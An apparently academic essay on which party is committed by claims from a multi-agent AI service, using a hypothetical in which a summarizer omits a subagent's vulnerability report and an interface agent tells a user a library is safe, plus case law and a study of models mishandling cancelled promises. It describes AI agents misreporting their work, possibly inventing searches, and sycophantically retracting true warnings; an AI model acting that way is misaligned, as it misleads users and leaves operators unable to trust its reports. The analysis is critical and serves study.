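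Under these rules, an operator can't get rid of a commitment just by announcing that a security firm now has it. The firm or the group has to make the transfer. But the rules don't require the user's consent, whereas contract law normally requires a creditor's consent before a new debtor can replace the original one. A group could add that requirement, since Singh lets a group's policies restrict each operation.

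The group can also release a debtor from a commitment. If the operator were both the debtor and the group, it could release itself from any commitment to a user who complained. For commitments to users, the group therefore has to be something wider than the operator, such as the legal system that the operator and the user both belong to.

Assertions fit this scheme less well than promises do, because nobody can make an assertion true after it is made. If L's developers fix the flaw a week later, L may then be safe to deploy, but the message was still false when the user read it. So the content needs to include a date, which Singh leaves out for simplicity, and to cover the duty to answer challenges.

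A later form of the notation helps with this. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, use C(debtor, creditor, condition, content), which means that the debtor owes the content if the condition holds. The third place now holds a condition instead of Singh's group. Let p be the claim that L was safe to deploy when the message appeared. Assertoric commitment to p then becomes two conditional commitments:

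- C(speaker, user, the user challenges p, the speaker defends p or withdraws it)
- C(speaker, user, p was false, the speaker accepts the sanction)

These correspond to the duty to give reasons and the liability to sanction. Writing them separately also makes it easy to see when a debtor can meet one but not the other.

### When one agent's act counts as another's

The notation leaves open who "the speaker" is. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a formal rule that can connect an agent's message to someone else's commitment. Governatori and Rotolo explain it in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency* with John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in the context C". For example, raising a hand counts as making a bid only in an auction. One official act can also count as another, as when a contract that one person makes in another's name has the same effects as if the other person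 had made it.

The expression EᵢA means that i brings about A, and the arrow ⇒ₛ means "counts, within the institution s, as". For the library case, the rule could be:

Eₐ(p appears as the service's reply) ⇒ₛ Eₒ(p is asserted to the user)

Here, a is the interface agent, o is the operator and s is the set of rules under which the service works. The right-hand side could also name a group, so that one member's act counts as the group's act. The rule doesn't depend on what the interface agent believes or intends, so it can apply to a language model as easily as to a person.

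Such rules have exceptions. In an auction, raising a hand might not count as a bid if the person is scratching their head. Governatori and Rotolo therefore use "defeasible" rules, which hold unless something overrides them. One kind of rule, called a defeater, can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite.

Quotation marks could work as a defeater. If the interface agent's reply quotes L's makers as saying that L is safe, the marks block the conclusion that the operator asserted it, but they don't show that the operator denied it. A stronger rule can override the defeater. For example, if the agent adds "We have checked this ourselves and it is correct," the operator has asserted that L is safe.

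### The complaint, written twice

Now suppose the user has found B's report in the log and complains that the service called L safe. If the interface agent is the debtor, the commitments are:

- C(interface agent, user, the user challenges p, the interface agent defends p or withdraws it)
- C(interface agent, user, p was false, the interface agent accepts the sanction)

The agent read only the summary. It can do what the upper line requires by replying, "The summary I received listed no vulnerabilities, but I withdraw what I said." If the agent has already stopped running, the user can't demand even that. The lower line is worth very little, since the agent has no money and it is doubtful whether anything counts as a sanction for it.

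The other agents' messages were internal, so in this notation their creditors are also agents. B's creditor is the orchestrator, and the summarizer's is the interface agent. Every agent could settle with its own creditor while the user receives only an apology and still has a vulnerable program.

If the operator is the debtor, the commitments are:

- C(operator, user, the user challenges p, the operator defends p or withdraws it)
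- C(operator, user, p was false, the operator accepts the sanction)

Whether the interface agent is still running no longer matters, because the operator can answer through another agent or an employee. The operator also has the whole log, so it can't defend p without addressing B's report, and it has money and customers to lose.

The operator may reply that the summarizer left out B's finding. Letia and Groza distinguish explaining a failure from justifying it. In their example, a seller misses a delivery date and says that a supplier hasn't sent the parts. This explains the delay, but doesn't show that the seller was entitled to deliver late. The supplier may never have agreed to send the parts, or the seller may not have paid for them. The operator's reply is weaker still, because the operator chose the summarizer and wrote its instructions. To justify the omission, the operator would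 have to appeal to a norm, such as an agreed term that the service doesn't give advice about deployment.

A third possibility is to make the system itself the debtor. Singh treats a named group as an agent that stays the same while its members change, so the team of agents could still owe the user an answer after the interface agent is gone. Since B's findings belong to the team, the team couldn't use the summary as an excuse either. It could meet the duty to give reasons much better than the interface agent alone, but it would have no more to lose than that agent does. Making the system the debtor might therefore satisfy a user who wants an explanation, but a user who wants compensation needs the operator.

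### Who can cancel an agent's promise

Operators can't assume that language models will apply such rules in an ordinary conversation. The October 2026 experiment in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested the rule on who may release a promise in a simulated company chat.

In one scenario, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone later tries to cancel the booking. Only someone with "standing" can release the assistant from its promise: Alice, a person she has named to decide, or anyone company policy allows to cancel. Alice's manager has no standing by default, because rank alone isn't enough.

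In different episodes, the researchers had Alice, her delegate, a colleague, her manager or a bot cancel, either directly or with only a hint. A colleague or the manager might report that Alice had cancelled, and a colleague might claim that the room was closed. In one variation, Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. Half of the episodes included a written policy on who may cancel. After the attempted cancellation, the assistant had to keep track of the promise through either a few more steps of chat or more than twenty. The researchers set aside 1,080 of the 1,440 episodes for the test itself.

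The researchers tested six models and counted two kinds of error: dropping a promise on the word of someone who had no standing to release the assistant from it, and carrying out a promise after someone with that standing had released the assistant.

Without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still booked the room (or did whatever else it had promised) in 69% of runs in which the person it had promised cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then ignored it a few turns later. Larger models seldom did this, but they accepted cancellations from the wrong people. When a colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped its promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Both also nearly always obeyed the manager, but it is debatable whether that is a mistake without a policy, and the researchers left those cases out of the error rates.

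Without the policy, five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who revived a request that Alice had cancelled, doing so in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

The written policy largely stopped the larger models from obeying people without standing, but it didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. Three models made that error more often when shown a record of whom they had made the promise to. Gemma-4-12B's error rate rose from 53% to 74%, because the record still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the record also showed the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

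In practice nobody would supply a perfect record, so the researchers also let five of the models keep their own ledger of promises and the status of each. The table gives percentages of runs. A run counts as "correct" only if the assistant also tells Alice when it acts on her delegate's cancellation or on a true claim that the task is impossible.

| Model | Carried out a released promise, no aid | Same, with ledger | Correct, no aid | Correct, with policy | Correct, with policy and ledger |
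|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 6 | 32 | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 0 | 35 | 63 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 4 | 36 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 0 | 29 | 49 | 83 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | not tested | 50 | 81 | not tested |

The ledger alone created a new problem. In 42% to 85% of runs, the models recorded cancellations as valid even when the person cancelling had no standing, and then acted on these records. They needed the policy to determine which cancellations to record. Adding the ledger to the policy improved all five models' scores, but only the gain for gpt-6-luna was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

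Without a policy, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so its errors mostly look like forgetting rather than mistakes about standing. The chats were scripted, and only the person the assistant had made the promise to could reply.

The lesson about records applies to assertions better than the rule about release does. Just as Alice can let the assistant off booking a room, a user can tell the interface agent, "Never mind, you don't have to explain," and the agent then no longer owes that user its reasons. But waiving an explanation doesn't make a false statement acceptable, especially for other people who received the same answer. An operator's record of assertions would also need a place for the debtor, which the ledger didn't need because the experiment assumed that the assistant itself owed what it had promised.

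### What a message records about its sender

FIPA messages have fields for the sender and the receiver. A go-between that forwards a message under the proxy rules becomes its sender, so the final receiver can't tell from the sender field who asked for the message.

A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together, doesn't fill this gap either. In version 0.3, from July 2025, the message format has no standard field for the person or company an agent is speaking for. Each message has the role "user" or "agent", depending on which side sent it, and the "user" may be another program. An agent's public profile, called an Agent Card, can name the organisation that provides the agent. The two sides identify themselves by ordinary web login methods, outside the messages.

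In the library case, the provider's name on the Agent Card would often identify the debtor. But if the operator had hired a security firm to answer users in the operator's name, the card might name the firm instead of the debtor. Developers can attach extra data to a message, such as "on behalf of the operator", but another company's agent may not be able to interpret it.

Even a standard field would contain only the sender's claim, so the receiver would also need a way to check it, such as the protocol in *Provable Authority*.

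### Debtors that aren't speakers

A protocol can stipulate who the debtor is, but that doesn't show that the debtor said anything. If an insurer agreed to cover losses from the service's false answers, a program could correctly record C(insurer, user, p was false, the insurer pays for the loss), even though the insurer never told the user that L is safe.

Singh's rule that an assertion commits the speaker applies only once we know who made the assertion, so it doesn't help to identify the speaker. The "counts as" rule can do this by stating that the interface agent's message counts as an assertion by the operator. But it holds only within a particular institution, and somebody has to write that institution's rules. An operator could write that every message counts as the interface agent's act and nobody else's, which would leave users with a claim only against an agent that can't pay them.

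Air Canada's defence, as the tribunal understood it, amounted to an operator's own rule that the agent is the debtor. The tribunal instead applied the law, which makes the operator the debtor. The two rules do not contradict each other in the notation, because their arrows are labelled with different institutions. A user with a complaint will naturally appeal to the law.

Neither set of rules can show that the interface agent is itself a speaker in the sense Butlin and Viebahn discuss. Similarly, maritime law lets creditors bring a claim against a ship, but this doesn't show that ships can make assertions.

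## How much of what was said binds the system, and for how long

Suppose "Library L is safe to deploy" is the system's assertion and the operator has to answer for it. The user may still have inferred more from the sentence than the operator is committed to. The commitment may also outlast the agent that wrote the sentence by months or years.

### "Safe to deploy" and "none were found"

The user asked whether L has any known unpatched vulnerability, so a reply that L is safe to deploy strongly suggests that it has none. But the agent could have added, "It does have one known flaw, in a feature you don't use," without contradicting itself. It would have contradicted itself by adding, "but it isn't safe to deploy." Philosophers often use this test to separate what a speaker implies from what the speaker states, since a speaker can cancel an implication but not a statement.

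On Marsili's definition, the system is committed to L being safe but has only implied that L has no known vulnerability. The user can easily ask, "So it has no known vulnerabilities?", and if the agent says yes, the system has asserted that too. If the user never asks, their complaint about the unmentioned vulnerability is that the operator misled them, not that it said something false.

Some claims bind the system although no agent wrote them, because they follow from what an agent did write. As Shapiro explains, Brandom thinks speakers are committed to the consequences of their assertions, including ones they haven't noticed. L isn't safe to deploy in any ordinary sense if it lets strangers read the customer files of anyone who installs it. An operator that has called L safe therefore can't then say that L exposes those files, unless it withdraws the first claim. The operator may not have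 to defend a consequence that nobody has pointed out.

"No known unpatched vulnerabilities were found" is a claim about searches, and in the library case it is false on the natural reading because B found one. Suppose instead that B had found nothing and C's scan had still timed out. The sentence would then have been true, though the user would probably have assumed that all the searches had finished. If an attacker then exploited a flaw that only the scan could have found, the operator would still have said nothing false. The sentence is therefore safer for the operator than "L is safe to deploy", but less useful to the user, who has to ask which searches the agents ran.

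### When the spokesperson chooses the words

No one at the operator wrote or approved the sentence about L. In Ludwig's view, a spokesperson with this kind of freedom is like a ghostwriter, because the principal explains its views and she decides how to put them. The principal can't have intended wording it never heard, so Ludwig attributes only the gist of what she says to the principal.

In February 2015, the State Department spokeswoman Marie Harf went on television to explain how the Obama administration meant to defeat ISIS. When the interviewer asked how better job opportunities would help, she answered, "I think there's a few stages here," and said that the current effort was to take the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. Ludwig thinks we could report that the administration asserted it had a plan in several stages. We wouldn't report it as asserting that Harf thought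 there were a few stages, although her sentence literally says that.

Language models also write "I think". If the interface agent had written, "I think L is safe to deploy," the operator would be committed to the claim that L is safe to deploy, perhaps with less confidence, but not to any claim about the agent's thoughts.

A principal can disavow details of its spokesperson's statement that were more specific than anything it intended. In April 2017, Donald Trump's spokesman Sean Spicer condemned the Syrian president's use of sarin gas by saying that even Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons. People did not take the administration to be committed to this claim. A principal can also disavow anything that goes beyond the spokesperson's brief or clearly contradicts it. If it instead endorses such a remark afterwards, it is committed to the remark as if it had intended it, though it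 can't pretend that it intended it all along.

Spokespersons can exploit this freedom. After Obama denied ordering surveillance of Trump, an interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether Trump believed the denial. She attacked the credibility of Obama's side and said, "I'm just not buying that." But she also said she couldn't speak for the president on whether he believed the accusation. Ludwig thinks this invited viewers to take her opinion as the administration's while leaving the administration free to deny it.

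The rule about details could release the operator of an AI service from nearly everything the service says. The operator had no intentions about L, so the whole answer is more specific than anything it intended. Ludwig discusses a similar case in a footnote. A principal can also authorize a spokesperson to settle its position, much as with a general power of attorney, and the principal is then committed to things it never intended. An interface agent needs this kind of authority to answer questions that nobody at the company has considered.

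The rule about details still applies to less important remarks. If the agent had added that L's developers are "the most careful people in the business", the operator could reasonably disavow the compliment, but not the answer to the user's question.

### Silence after a complaint

Suppose the operator has told both the agent and its users that the service never gives advice on deployment. The agent still says that L is safe to deploy. The operator can disavow this, but may lose that option if it says nothing. Ludwig suggests that in many contexts a principal endorses whatever it doesn't disavow, even if the spokesperson said more than she was authorized to say. This holds only if it is clear that the principal knows what she said and has had a chance to object.

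If the user asks the operator whether it stands by the answer, and a month passes without a reply, both conditions seem to hold. An operator that only stores its logs doesn't know what its agents told anyone. Once an employee reads the conversation, the operator does know, and that is enough even if she hasn't seen B's report, because people can endorse a statement without knowing that it is false. But the user doesn't know that she read it, so the user can't infer anything from her silence. Her reading the conversation matters more for blame. If she also read B's report and did nothing, the operator let the user go on relying on an answer that it had good reason to think false.

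An automatic monitor might also notice the contradiction and send an alert to an inbox that nobody opens, so nobody at the operator would know about the message. Still, a company that sets up a complaints address usually can't excuse itself by saying it never opened the letters, and the same seems fair for alerts it asked for.

Courts have considered notice mainly to decide whether a company was at fault, which is a separate issue from endorsement but depends on similar facts. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a suit brought by an activist, Judge Adams (2026) explained that a plaintiff must eventually show actual malice in the particular people responsible for a publication. Presumably, it would not be enough to show that the organisation had the information somewhere in its files.

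Starbuck says that he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and that he wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came after those letters. Google objected that he hadn't said what the letters contained. The judge let the case continue because the letters might have identified the same statements and reached people who could have stopped them. She also noted that courts have allowed a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice. So far she has decided only that Starbuck may try to prove his case.

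The Munich publishers first complained to Google by email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers used its online form. LG München I thought that a company's duty to check an AI overview might arise only after someone had complained. But even after the publishers complained, Google hadn't compared the overview with the websites it was based on.

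### Giving reasons after the agents have stopped

Shapiro stresses that an assertion's normative effects last until the speaker withdraws it. Closing the chat or shutting down the agents therefore doesn't end the operator's commitment. The claim was about L at the time of the message, so a year later the operator still has to defend it as a claim about L at that time.

According to Brandom, a speaker can defend a claim by inferring it from other claims, by appealing to their own observation, or by deferring to someone else. A new copy of the interface agent didn't observe the searches, but it can defer to the agents that ran them by saying, "Subagent A searched the public database and found no entry for L." The log makes this reply possible, but someone still has to pick out the relevant entry and offer it as a reason. If an operator answers "How do you know?" by sending the user ten thousand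 lines of the log, the user has to find the reason themselves.

The log also contains B's report. According to Brandom, a conflicting claim from someone with an equal right to make it is a challenge that the speaker has to meet, so the agent has to withdraw the answer unless it can show that B was wrong.

If the operator has deleted the log, it can search again. A new search might show that L was safe all along, but not that the operator had good reason to say so at the time. An agent without the log might also describe a plausible search that never took place, which would add a second false assertion, this time about the service's own work.

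### Other sessions and other copies

The next day, the user asks the same question in a new chat, and another copy of the interface agent replies, "L has a confirmed, unpatched vulnerability." As with two agents that give different answers in one chat, the operator has contradicted itself, although neither copy has.

Shapiro mentions "Socratic" challenges, which show that a speaker has made incompatible assertions. The user can make one by pasting the old answer into the new chat. It wouldn't be enough for the new copy to reply that it has no memory of the earlier conversation. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observed in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that many chatbots kept no context once the user closed the window, and that users might not know whether theirs did. The lost context can explain why the second copy didn't mention the first answer, but the operator decided how much its agents would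 remember. If one branch of a bank promises a customer that an account has no fees and another branch charges them, the bank can't defend itself by saying that the branches don't share notes.

Different answers aren't always inconsistent. If the flaw became public overnight, both copies may have been right when they answered. If two companies use the same model and one calls L safe while the other warns against it, neither company has contradicted itself, since neither is committed to what the other tells its customers. If the operator replaces the model overnight, the operator is still committed to the old model's answers.

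### Acting as if it were true

Ludwig thinks that people who assert something also let their audience rely on them to act accordingly, and that groups commit themselves in a similar way.

Suppose the user asks the same service to install L, and its coding agent refuses because L is on the operator's list of insecure packages. The refusal doesn't retract the earlier answer, but the user can fairly ask the operator why it won't install a library it called safe. Installing L just to be consistent would be perverse. If the list is right, the operator should withdraw the answer.

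### Who can take it back

An employee or a later copy of the interface agent can retract the message on the operator's behalf, just as a new spokesperson can retract what her predecessor said. Subagent B can't, even though it had the right information, because it has no authority to tell the user anything. The user can't retract it either, and can only excuse the operator from giving an explanation.

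A retraction also has to reach the people who heard the original claim. In the Munich case, Google argued that its system had since revised the overview, and later versions did warn searchers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. LG München I issued the injunction anyway. The revision helps people who search later, but someone who read the old overview has no way of knowing that Google no longer asserts it. A chat service operator could do better, because it often has a record of whom it told.

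On Shapiro's formulation, a speaker has to respond to challenges, which doesn't obviously require the operator to contact those users if they haven't complained. But the operator remains answerable to them until it retracts. If it also knows that they are running vulnerable software because of its advice, it surely ought to warn them, whatever the theory of assertion requires.

### "I was wrong"

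Chatbots readily admit mistakes. In October 2024, someone told Microsoft's Copilot at the start of a chat that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, though nothing in the chat showed what the answer had been about.

Magnus and colleagues argue that such apologies are at best "rote", like a bank's recorded apology for a delay. They contrast these with Nick Smith's ideal of a categorical apology, which has twelve typical features, including accepting blame, feeling regret, and committing to not doing it again. They think chatbots lack the first-person beliefs and moral agency that this requires. Even if a chatbot does better next time, that doesn't show that it had a change of heart.

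They grant, for the sake of argument, Mallory's idea that we can learn from a chatbot by pretending that it asserts things, but they don't extend this to apologies. Pretending that a chatbot has told us something about L can teach us about L, but pretending that it is sorry mostly adds to our picture of an imaginary character.

Withdrawing a statement requires much less than apologising for it. If a bank's computer sends a notice that reads "The balance we gave you on Monday was wrong", the bank has withdrawn the figure, whether or not the computer feels remorse. Similarly, if an interface agent with the authority to answer the user writes, "I was wrong about L. It has a confirmed vulnerability, so don't deploy it", this withdraws the earlier answer. The user also learns about the vulnerability, so the message would be useful even on Mallory's view.

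Copilot's apology didn't withdraw anything, because neither side had identified which statement it referred to. "I was wrong" has to refer to a particular claim, and after a long conversation it may not be obvious which one.

Magnus and colleagues also point out that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Suppose the agent correctly warned the user about L, the user objected, "Surely they've fixed that by now," and the agent replied, "You're right, I was wrong." This would be a real retraction, though made for a bad reason, and the operator would no longer stand behind a true warning. Shapiro notes that speakers who assert things lightly and retract them whenever challenged may lose credibility. A user who has seen an agent give in like this has less reason to trust its claims or its corrections.

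A retraction also doesn't undo what has already happened. If an attacker exploits the flaw on Tuesday, a correction on Wednesday doesn't excuse Monday's answer. But the operator can make a credible commitment to reform, which Magnus and colleagues find missing from a chatbot's apology. It could change the summarizer's instructions to require that the summary include every vulnerability a subagent reports.

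### "AI can make mistakes"

Many AI services display a general warning that their answers may be wrong. The best-known ruling on such warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely reported that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled against him without a trial.

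Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's holding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

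The court gave two other reasons, each sufficient on its own. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, since knowing that a product can make mistakes isn't negligence in itself. He also had no damages to recover. He admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he couldn't get punitive damages, partly because he had never requested a retraction.

The law firm Benesch reads the ruling in *Walters v OpenAI* as holding that the disclaimer effectively defeated the claim that a reasonable reader would take ChatGPT's statements as assertions of fact. This reading seems too strong, because the court relied on what the user, Riehl, knew as well as on the warnings. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust AI more and build it into their work.

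Later rulings haven't settled this. Google relied on *Walters* in the Starbuck case, but Adams replied that the Georgia court had decided only after seeing the evidence, whereas she didn't yet know what Google's warnings said or which users had seen them. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built its AI to defame him, and Google cited no case on whether a disclaimer helps against such a claim. Delaware law, unlike the Georgia test as Google described it, doesn't require anyone to have believed the statement.

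The Munich court didn't have to rule on a clear warning either, since it found nothing in the overview itself to suggest that it might be unreliable. But it noted that the overviews would lose much of their use if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link, and that point applies to warnings too.

These cases are about people defamed by a chatbot, who usually never see the disclaimer. A service's obligations to its own users are a separate question. All speakers make mistakes, and saying so in general doesn't withdraw any particular claim. Suppose a pharmacy has a sign saying "Our staff sometimes make mistakes," and a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. The customer can still ask how the pharmacist knows, and the pharmacist can't point to the sign and say she was only guessing.

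So a general warning leaves the commitment in place. It may affect how far a user can reasonably rely on an answer without checking it, particularly if checking is easy and a mistake would be serious, and a court might consider this when deciding who bears a loss. A specific warning can keep an answer from being an assertion at all. By Marsili's test, the agent would have been guessing if it had written, "I couldn't check L properly, but my guess is that it's safe."

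Some disclaimers concern authority rather than accuracy, such as "Nothing this assistant says represents the company's views." Much like Sanders on television, an operator that prints this under the box where it answers customers wants users to act on the answers and wants to be able to say later that they were not its own. Schneier on Security objects to letting a company honour its chatbot's statements when it wants to and disavow them when it doesn't. If the operator offers no other source of answers, users can reasonably ignore the disclaimer and treat the answers as the company's.

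### The commitments in the library case

Suppose the chat window carries the usual warning that AI can make mistakes, and nobody has yet withdrawn "Library L is safe to deploy." The system, and so the operator behind it, is committed to the following:

- L was safe to deploy when the message appeared, along with whatever follows from that.
- If the user challenges this, someone with the authority to answer will defend it or withdraw it, even if every agent that worked on the question has stopped running.
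- If it was false, the operator is open to criticism for having said it.
- The service will treat L as safe in its other dealings with the user, or else take the answer back.

It is not committed to these:

- L has no known unpatched vulnerability. The message implied this and so misled the user, but it didn't state it.
- All three subagents finished their searches, or agreed with the answer.
- No known unpatched vulnerabilities were found. The summarizer wrote this only for the interface agent.
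- L has the vulnerability that B reported. The operator has evidence of this in its log, but it hasn't told the user.
- L will still be safe next month.
- The operator will pay for the user's losses. That depends on the law and on any contract between them.
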